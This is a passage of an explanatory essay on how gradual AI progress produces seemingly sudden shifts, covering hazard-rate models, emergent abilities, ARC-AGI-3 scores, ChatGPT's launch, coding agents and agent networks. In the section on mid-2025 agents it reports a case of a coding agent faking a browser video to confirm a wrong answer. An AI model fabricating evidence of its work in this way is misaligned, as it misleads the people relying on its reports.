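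Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison, and he warned that other kinds of tasks might behave differently. People did not seem to follow the curve. In METR's data they succeeded half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the graph may have combined people with different levels of skill.

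In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve,

chance of success = e^(−(t ÷ s)ᵏ),

in which s sets the overall scale and k describes how the risk changes. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which suggested that an agent that survived the start of a task became less likely to fail. The change matters most at high reliability. With k at 0.6, the agent with a two-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about six seconds.

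But a curve that covers many tasks can't show what happens within one of them. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 160 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 minutes on the other half, and that the hazard rate is constant within each task. The agent will succeed on 45% of 40-minute tasks and 36% of 80-minute tasks, with almost all of the 80-minute successes coming from the easier half. If a single half-life applied to all tasks and gave the same 45% at 40 minutes, the agent would succeed on only 20% of 80-minute tasks. The hazard rate therefore seems to decline with length, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

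In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that horizon curves of the usual shapes can never rule out a hazard rate that rises during a task, however precisely the curves are measured. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If they usually all succeed or all fail, differences between tasks must account for much of the curve. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found that the evidence didn't clearly favour a falling hazard rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, it favoured a rising one. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The calculation also relies on several assumptions that can't be checked against the data, so nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

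### Repaired mistakes and linked mistakes

The formula pⁿ assumes that every error is fatal, but a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If an agent catches and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes, its effective error rate is (1 − p) × (1 − c). At 98% accuracy, an agent that repairs half of its mistakes does as well as one with 99% accuracy, finishing 37% of 100-step tasks instead of 13%. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, it finishes 82%. An agent can therefore become capable of long tasks by getting better at checking its work, even if its first attempts don't improve.

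This calculation assumes that repairing a mistake takes no extra work and that the agent can recognize its mistakes, but neither is guaranteed. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their own answers and found that this did not fully prevent earlier errors from causing new ones.

The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to get many steps wrong, while one that understands it may get them all right. Suppose an agent has perfect accuracy on half of its tasks and 96% accuracy per step on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 98%, but it finishes 51% of 100-step tasks, about four times as many as an agent with 98% accuracy per step on every task.

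METR's data contain strong signs of such links. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In 83% of cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Progress then comes partly from mastering one kind of task after another. Someone who does only one kind of task may see an agent go from useless to reliable at it, while the average over all tasks rises gradually.

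### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about similar arithmetic for model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) highlighted tasks on which small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea in several sciences, Wei and colleagues took the underlying notion from the physicist Philip Anderson's article "More is Different", in which a change of quantity becomes a change of quality.

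*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) found that people have since also applied the word to abilities that nobody trained a model to have, and to internal "world models" that form while a model learns to predict text. A model could acquire either gradually, so only the claim about sharp improvement with scale matters here.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a grader gives credit only if all of them are right. The chance of getting credit is again pⁿ, where p is now the chance of getting each symbol right and n is the number of symbols. Models that get 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% of individual symbols right will then score about 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 82%. Accuracy per symbol improves smoothly, but the score stays near zero and then rises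 sharply.

Smooth progress can produce a sharp curve, but the sharp curve can still matter. A user who needs a correct phone number gains nothing from nine correct digits out of ten. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it is sharp on an all-or-nothing measure and smooth on a finer one. The all-or-nothing measure may be the right one for deciding whether to use the model, but the finer measure is more useful for predicting the change because it shows improvement earlier.

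All-or-nothing scoring does not seem to explain every case. Wei and colleagues had rescored three tasks with measures that gave partial credit, and the sharp rise remained in all three. Du and colleagues also objected, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), that some of the smooth measures can improve when a model has learned nothing relevant. One of these is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's stated probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better.

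Suppose each question has four options, and each is correct equally often. A model that always assigns a probability of 70% to the first option and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that always assigns 25% to every option scores 0.75. The second model's lower score looks better, but neither model has learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A smooth curve on this measure could therefore hide the moment when a model learns to do so.

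Du and colleagues proposed looking at a model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, instead of the model's size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they found some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, and that this threshold remained even with continuous measures of performance. Developers can often predict the loss well, which makes the timing of these abilities less mysterious. But they still have to find out which level matters for each ability, and they may learn that only after a model has crossed it.

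*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear abruptly within a training run, at times that depend on the random numbers used to start training. Each ability appeared at the same time as an attention pattern, in which the model draws on particular earlier parts of the text. When the researchers copied the pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability could appear there too. Larger models acquired abilities earlier and in more of their runs.

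Averaging can reverse Schaeffer's point, because the average over many runs may be smooth even when every run has a jump. If 10% of small models, 40% of medium ones and 80% of large ones have learned a skill, the average score rises steadily with size, although no model has half-learned it. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that the ability itself develops smoothly.

Some of these jumps may be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied how 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point acquired induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has appeared before and continue it in the same way. Induction depends on a simpler component that keeps track of the previous word. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction, with a rank correlation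 of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 training steps in advance, about 15% of the run.

Howe also tested the warning sign where it was likely to fail. In an artificial language where tracking the previous word was useful in itself, all ten models that couldn't develop induction still showed the sign. A stricter rule, based on more of the mechanism, produced no false alarms. The results suggest that an abrupt ability need not be a surprise. But they cover only small models and a few abilities whose workings researchers already understood, and nobody has a comparable list of precursors for running a software project.

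### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, AI scores on a set of puzzle games rose sharply in six months while the ECI rose at close to its usual rate. The games make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player sees a coloured grid and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games on first contact, but the best AI model at the March launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its usual rate of 14 or 15 points a year, the ECI would have gained only six or seven points in that time.

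A test has a lowest and a highest possible score, so a graph of scores against ability often has an S shape. The simplest such graph is the logistic curve:

score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − m) ÷ w)),

where a is the model's ability, m is the ability at which it would score 50%, and w sets how gradual the rise is. On this curve, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by the same amount. The odds here are the score divided by what remains up to 100%.

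From March to September the odds rose about 335-fold, from 0.005 to 1.68. If the ECI rose by six and a half points, each point would have multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Starting from 0.5%, successive points would give scores of roughly 1%, 3%, 7%, 14%, 29%, 49% and 70%. The sixth ECI point would add twenty percentage points to the score, compared with less than one for the first.

Two endpoints can't test this explanation, because some logistic curve will pass through any two scores. The scores in between are a better check.

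| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Odds | Odds compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.005 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 | 5.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 | 5.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 | 3.9 times |

Astra's gain over Opus 5 is the largest in the table when measured in percentage points, but it is smaller than the two gains before it when measured in odds. These scores fit the middle of an S-curve better than a leap by one model, although ARC Prize described Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

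The rules of the benchmark make the curve steeper. ARC Prize squares a model's efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many moves as a person earns only 25% of the credit for a level. Players must also finish the levels in order, so errors multiply across levels as they do across the steps of a long task, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that plays as efficiently as a person but has only a 20% chance of passing each level would average about 2%. With a 50% chance it would average 12%, and with a 90% chance it would average 69%.

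ARC Prize found that once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Its score therefore jumped from almost no credit to nearly full credit, one game at a time. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need many more moves than people.

The early scores are too close to zero to show whether a model is about to improve rapidly or is years away from doing so. The set used for these tests has 55 games, and completing the introductory level of one game at a person's pace adds about 0.12% to the total. Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% is therefore equivalent to completing about four introductory levels at that pace. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the model's score as 0.25% in March, before ARC Prize revised the scoring. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according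 to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The comparison between March and September isn't perfectly fair either. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize changed its instructions when it tested Opus 4.8, inviting models to carry notes from one turn to the next, and didn't retest the earlier models because of the cost. Some of the early rise may have come from the new instructions.

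Software outside the model can have a much larger effect. Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories. OpenAI had demonstrated the effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model had passed any level beyond the first in one game under the official conditions, but Sol solved all six after OpenAI turned on two settings. This is a capability overhang, an ability that a model already has but nobody has used yet. When someone finds the right settings, the ability can appear suddenly without any change in the model.

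If general ability rises smoothly, scores on easy tests approach their maximum while scores on hard ones are still near zero. A real jump would raise scores on easy, medium and hard tests at the same time, and would put a broad index such as the ECI well above its trend. It would also multiply the odds of success on a single test by much more than earlier models had.

Astra doesn't fit that description. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on the broad Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra could still have made a narrower jump in whatever skill lets a model learn an unfamiliar game. To test for that, researchers would need other benchmarks that require the same skill at different levels of difficulty.

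### Why the arithmetic gives no dates

Nobody could have extrapolated from the ARC-AGI-3 scores available in April, because they were still too close to zero. By July scores had risen enough to show a trend, and Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if it continued after Sol's 7.8%, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. A later version of Astra had reached 100% by December, although only with a provider's own scaffold, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

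Predicting when a new ability will arrive requires knowing how many steps the task has, how fast errors are falling and how reliable the agent must be before people will use it. Even the choice of curve can move the predicted date by more than a year. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a given job, its time horizon doubles every four months, and its users insist on 99% reliability. They will wait about two years if the hazard rate is constant, but almost three and a half if k is 0.6. Ord points out that the available data aren't enough to determine how quickly success falls off at such high levels of reliability.

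Even after a sudden ability appears, the arithmetic doesn't show what caused it. The cause may have been gradual improvement, as in pⁿ, a new software setting, or an abrupt change during training. To tell these apart, researchers need measurements of the smaller skills from before the ability appeared, as well as the final score.

The mathematics supports the accumulation argument's claim that an ability can appear suddenly without a sudden cause. It also means that a very low score is poor evidence that an ability is far away. An agent with 95% accuracy per step finishes about one 100-step task in 170. If its error rate halves every four months, within ten months it will finish more than a third of them, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the halving will continue.

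## Two sudden shifts built from small steps: ChatGPT and coding agents

ChatGPT in late 2022 and coding agents in late 2025 both seemed to arrive within weeks, although the models behind them had been improving for years. There are fairly good records of what existed before ChatGPT and how quickly people took it up. For coding agents, programmers' accounts of a sudden change can be checked against METR's measurements from the same months.

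### ChatGPT

By November 2022, developers had been paying OpenAI for about two years to send text to GPT-3 from their own programs. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback to develop InstructGPT, which followed instructions better than GPT-3. In this method, people first write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Further training steers the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.

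The model underneath ChatGPT wasn't new either. According to OpenAI (2022), it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. In the week of the launch, OpenAI also offered developers another model from the series, text-davinci-003. VentureBeat reported that it was better at complex instructions and longer texts.

ChatGPT added conversational training and a free web page. OpenAI's trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with InstructGPT's data. The model could answer follow-up questions, and anyone could try it by typing into a box. OpenAI said it used the same training methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

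According to an account quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023), some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. GPT-3 had taken two years to reach that number (Thompson 2022, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*).

Estimates of ChatGPT's early growth differ. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) gives 100 million users in January, two months after the launch. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* gives more than 30 million after two months, citing two people who knew the figures. Even at the lower figure, ChatGPT grew far faster than GPT-3, which averaged half a million new users a year and would have taken 60 years to reach 30 million. The comparison is rough because it assumes linear growth and compares users of a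 developer product with visitors to a free page. By November 2023, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

Adoption jumped, but many researchers didn't think the technology had. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was well put together but "nothing revolutionary". NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other laboratories. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, reports that AI researchers generally agreed with him about the techniques.

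Carpenter replied that LeCun's account was incomplete, because users care about the experience and ChatGPT had "attained a certain threshold of reliability". Meta had released two similar systems in the months before ChatGPT. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3 sometimes gave incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial answers, and the company took down a demo of Galactica, its science model, after three days.

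BlenderBot 3 had a free chat page but gave poor answers, and it flopped. The earlier GPT-3.5 models gave better answers but were available only through developer tools, and they didn't attract a mass audience. ChatGPT had both good answers and a free page. This fits the accumulation argument that an event needing several conditions can't happen until the last one is met. The comparison is rough, though, because the products also differed in their makers and training, and Carpenter doesn't measure the reliability threshold.

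There was also a capability overhang, since the underlying model existed for most of a year before the public could chat with it. Nobody can tell how much of ChatGPT's success came from the free web page and how much from the conversational training, because OpenAI released them together. But it seems clear that the timing of the shift depended on a company's decision to release a product as well as on the models' abilities. A forecaster who looked only at test scores could not have predicted when it would happen.

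GPT-3 is a partial answer to AI Impacts' objection that important things seldom start from nothing. It was a halfway version of ChatGPT, and it did have an effect, reaching a million users in two years. But ChatGPT's effect was much larger, by more than the difference in technique would suggest.

### From autocomplete to agents

AI tools for programmers developed in stages. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, worked like the autocomplete on a phone, suggesting the next few lines as the programmer typed. With a chat tool, a programmer could ask for a whole function, but then had to paste it into the program, run it and paste any error message back into the chat. A coding agent adds the code to the program, runs it and responds to any error messages itself.

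The last stage took a while to become useful. At the end of 2024, Willison wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) that agents still hadn't really happened. His review of the following year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), describes the spread of "reasoning" models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and reached nearly every major laboratory by the end of 2025. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Code suits this training because a computer can run it and see whether it passes the tests.

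The agents of mid-2025 were useful but unreliable. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then produced a video that seemed to confirm its latest answer. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the video showed an artificial browser environment set up to fake the result. Luu still used agents more and more, and heavily by the second half of the year.

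### Karpathy's change of mind

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla and an early researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known account of a sudden change. In October 2025 he said of AI agents, "They just don't work", and predicted a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November he wrote about 80% of his code manually and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming.

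In February 2026 he went further, writing in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that programming had changed "specifically this last December" and that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent had built in 30 minutes. It would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

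Karpathy's own figures suggest a less abrupt change. If agents did a fifth of his coding in November, they already worked to some extent. His October complaint also covered problems beyond coding, including poor memory and trouble with complex computer tasks. He qualified his praise too, saying that agents still made conceptual errors like those of a hasty junior developer and advising people to watch them "like a hawk" on code that mattered.

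In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon rises from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is log₂(320 ÷ 214), or 0.58 doublings. At METR's rate since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, that gain would take 76 days. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days later, so Opus 4.5 was about a month behind the trend.

But METR had also measured both models on its older set of tasks, with a different result.

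| | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minutes) | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (minutes) | 289 | 320 |
| Gain in doublings | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Doubling time since 2023 (days) | 165 | 131 |
| Time the gain would take at that rate (days) | 176 | 76 |
| Time elapsed (days) | 109 | 109 |
| Position relative to trend | 67 days ahead | 33 days behind |

On the older tasks, Opus 4.5 was a little over two months early. That is far less than a jump of several years, but it is enough that we can't be confident nothing unusual happened. METR prefers the newer set, which has more than twice as many long tasks.

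The error intervals are also wide. On the newer tasks, METR's interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5. Comparing opposite ends of the two intervals gives anything from a large fall to a gain of 2.6 doublings, though this range overstates the uncertainty about the change. METR tested both models on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would tend to raise both estimates. Even so, the data are too imprecise to distinguish steady progress from a modest jump.

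The table also doesn't cover everything that programmers credited. It has no figure for GPT-5.2, the other new model they often mentioned. METR also runs models in its own test software, so it would miss any improvement in a product such as Claude Code. The software can affect the results. When METR ran o3 on the same tasks in two setups, the estimated horizon was 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other. METR's measurements show no clear jump in the models, but they don't cover the whole product that Karpathy was using.

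### Why the change felt sudden

A small improvement can completely change a user's decision about handing over work. Suppose a job takes two hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 85 minutes. If the agent fails, the user does the job by hand after all. On average, handing the job over saves time only if

chance of success > time to instruct and check ÷ time by hand.

In this case the bar is 85 ÷ 120, or 71%. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, an agent with GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would finish 68% of two-hour tasks, and one with Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would finish 77%. Only the second rate is above the bar, so it would make sense for a user with many such jobs to go from handing over none of them to handing over all.

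The switch would make little difference to the user's output. Handing a job to the first agent adds about four minutes to the user's time on average, while handing it to the second saves seven or eight. The agent's share of the work rises from nothing to everything, but the user saves only about 6% of the two hours. Karpathy's change from 20% to 80% is therefore poor evidence of how much the agents had improved. He said the main effect was that he could do more things, rather than work faster.

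Better scaffolds lower the bar. If new software cut the time spent instructing and checking from 85 minutes to 75, the bar would fall to 63%, and even the older model would clear it. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, gives the scaffold part of the credit. His *November Inflection* (2026) describes Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness" (another word for scaffold) as a key moment.

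Programmers have different jobs and standards, so one would expect them to switch at different times. For many to switch together, something has to make them try the tools at the same time. Fowler suggests it was the Christmas break, which gave people who were usually too busy a couple of weeks to experiment. Word of mouth probably helped too, as well-known programmers such as Karpathy described their results in public.

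Many people recognized the shift only afterwards. Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand sometime in late 2025 without realizing it would be his last. Willison said in a talk that it "took a little while" to become clear that the agents had got good in November (summarized in sahilds1, 2026, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*).

Programmers still disagree about whether the models themselves improved suddenly. In January, Willison (2026) described models that get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which is almost exactly the accumulation argument. Conffab's *WTF Happened in 2025?* (2026) calls the change a "step function" in the ability of all agentic coding systems. Max Woolf, a former sceptic, thought Opus 4.5 was an order of magnitude better than models released only months earlier.

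This evidence is nearly all testimony, and the sample is biased because programmers for whom nothing changed had little reason to write about it. One record of behaviour supports the testimony, a graph of code contributions by Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *november-2025-inflection*. It shows scattered activity from June to November and a marked rise from December to February. But it covers only one person and can't show whether the cause was a better model, a better scaffold or more enthusiasm.

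The case for a threshold in coding agents is therefore plausible but weaker than the case for ChatGPT, which adoption figures support. The case for clustering is weaker still, because although a better model, a better scaffold and some free time arrived close together, nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### Did programmers produce more?

Studies of output suggest a smaller and more gradual change than the testimony does. In METR's first randomised trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026).

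METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

These numbers probably understate AI's benefit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, because the trial might forbid using AI on it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged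 some developers.

The refusals are good evidence that developers had come to depend on their agents, but not of how much faster they worked with them. METR found in its first study that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

METR later tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This suggests that better models continued to speed up work after the supposed turning point, at least on one well-defined task. The pilot did not measure the benefit compared with working without AI.

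OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that agents kept improving rather than changing all at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Even if agents "basically worked" from December, they still failed at more than three-quarters of these tasks in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

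The share of code that AI writes varies widely by setting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, Claude Code wrote only about 4% of commits, or recorded changes, according to METR's February post. These shares aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure counts a single tool and Anthropic's comes from a company using its own product. But the gap suggests that most programmers used AI far less than the early adopters who described a revolution.

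More code also does not necessarily mean more useful work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates from this that each researcher's total output at least doubled. If output grew with the square root of code, for example, eight times as much code would yield 2.8 times the output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Karpathy's complaint that agents sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do is a reason to doubt that assumption. Others at METR also disagree with the analysis.

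One dataset does show a sharp rise at about the right time. Lupa.cz's *Vývojáři díky AI píšou dvakrát víc kódu*, an article in Czech, reports that the pace of work of 676 developers at six large technology companies rose by 116% over five quarters. Growth was slow for months, then steep from the start of 2026. Among the 418 developers who were there throughout, the rise was 98%, so new hires can't explain most of it. But the figures come from a company that sells this kind of analysis, and the article notes that more code doesn't guarantee more profit.

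A larger study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, covering more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, found much smaller effects. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that companies produced 30% more lines of code after introducing coding agents, but that the study found no statistically significant increase in software releases or in the rate at which companies completed planned tasks. Although 95% of the companies had introduced agents, the agents accounted for only 10.8% of merge requests (proposals to change the shared code). The data end about four months after Opus 4.5 appeared and include many months of weaker agents, so they may miss later gains.

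Human review had become the bottleneck. Merge requests took 49% longer to go through, and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. Suppose a feature used to take ten days to write and ten to get through review. If an agent halved the writing time but review took 49% longer, the feature would be ready in 19.9 days instead of 20. So an agent can be good enough for a programmer to hand over most of the writing without the company releasing software any faster.

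## How connecting many agents can change what they do

The small steps discussed so far have been improvements in a single agent or its software. A group of agents can also start to behave differently when it grows, when its members become better connected, or when someone supplies a missing part, even if no agent in it improves. Simple models of such changes existed long before language models, and researchers have now tested some of them on groups of agents.

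### Adoption thresholds

In his 1978 article "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior", the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled how a crowd comes to act together, for example in a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will act once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the next, and so on until all 100 have joined. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but nobody is willing to act second, so only the first person acts.

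Someone who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude that the first crowd was angry and the second was calm. An opinion survey wouldn't have revealed the difference unless it measured every threshold exactly.

A chain in which each person depends on one other is unusually fragile, but Granovetter found a similarly abrupt change when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is 12, only about four people in 100 join. If the standard deviation is 12.5, nearly everyone does, because the wider spread leaves slightly more people with very low thresholds, enough to lead the rest to join.

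A forecaster using this model can sometimes calculate how likely an outcome is without being able to say which outcome will occur. Suppose the forecaster knows only that each of the 100 thresholds is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The chance that nobody has a threshold of 0, in which case nothing happens, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that everyone joins is 101⁹⁹ ÷ 100¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7%.

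The thresholds that matter in a network of AI agents may be those of the owners, who connect their agents to a site once enough other people have connected theirs. If so, a site that grows explosively may differ very little from an earlier one that failed.

### Connectivity

The standard model of connection is a random network, in which every pair of members has the same small chance of being linked. Let c be the average number of links per member, and let S be the share of members in the largest connected group, where anyone can reach anyone else by following links. In a very large network,

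S = 1 − e^(−cS).

The reason is that a member is outside the group only if none of its links leads into the group. On average cS of its links do, so the chance that none do is e^(−cS). That chance must equal 1 − S, the share of members outside the group.

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so the network consists of small, separate groups. If c is above 1, a single large group appears. Adding agents can be enough to push a network past this point. In the table, any two agents have a one-in-a-million chance of being linked, so c depends only on the number of agents.

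| Agents | Average links (c) | Share in the largest group (S) | Chance that two random agents can reach each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 0.9 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1.1 million | 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 million | 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 million | 2 | 80% | 63% |

Between the first two rows, the population grows by less than a quarter, yet a connected group of nearly 200,000 agents forms. S bends sharply upward but doesn't jump, because just above the critical point it is roughly 2(c − 1), which starts from zero. Anyone tracking the average number of links could see the change coming, but someone tracking only the largest group would have almost nothing to extrapolate from.

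All agents on a public site can read the same pages, so they are not linked at random. Clark compares such a site to a giant scratchpad that every agent can read and write on. The site can connect a whole population of agents on the day it opens, skipping the intermediate stages in the middle rows of the table.

### Combination and capability overhang

A lasting network of agents needs several conditions to hold at once. Each agent needs a capable model, tools, memory, a schedule that wakes it when its owner is away, and a shared page where it can reach the others. Agents with only four of these may show little more group behaviour than agents with none.

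Until the last part arrives, the models may have a capability overhang, meaning abilities that aren't yet being used, as the model behind ChatGPT did. An overhang makes sudden change possible because the last part may take much less time and money to produce than the others. Developers need months to train a new model, but within days a free program or a web page can reach everyone who already has access to one.

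Clark, who works at Anthropic, describes Moltbook as a combination of this kind. OpenClaw gave an agent access to everything on its owner's computer, and Moltbook gave many such agents a place to interact. He called the result a "wright brothers demo". The comparison is dramatic but also modest, because the Wright brothers' first flights showed what was possible but had little practical use.

After a product succeeds, people can easily claim that all the parts were already there. A claim of overhang should name the missing part and give evidence that the rest would have worked. The best evidence comes from changing only that part, as OpenAI did when it changed only GPT-5.6 Sol's settings on ARC-AGI-3.

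Whether the claim holds also depends on which effect it is about. A coding agent is useful to its owner without any shared page, so AI Impacts' objection that halfway versions are usually worth something applies to that usefulness. The group's behaviour is the only effect that can't appear until the last part is in place.

### Conventions among copies of one model

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents could settle on a common name for something without being told to. They gave 24 copies of a model a list of ten letters to choose from. In each game, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

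The researchers ran the game up to 40 times with each of four models, three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups as large as 200 agreed about as quickly.

Some letters won more often than single copies' preferences would suggest. Given a choice between Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no experience chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not a detectable preference. By the third game, a copy was about 56% likely to choose M. The copies responded differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on the letter, and each further success with M added to its lead.

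Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added copies that always used the other one. Earlier experiments with people had found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one copy in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the committed copies had to displace.

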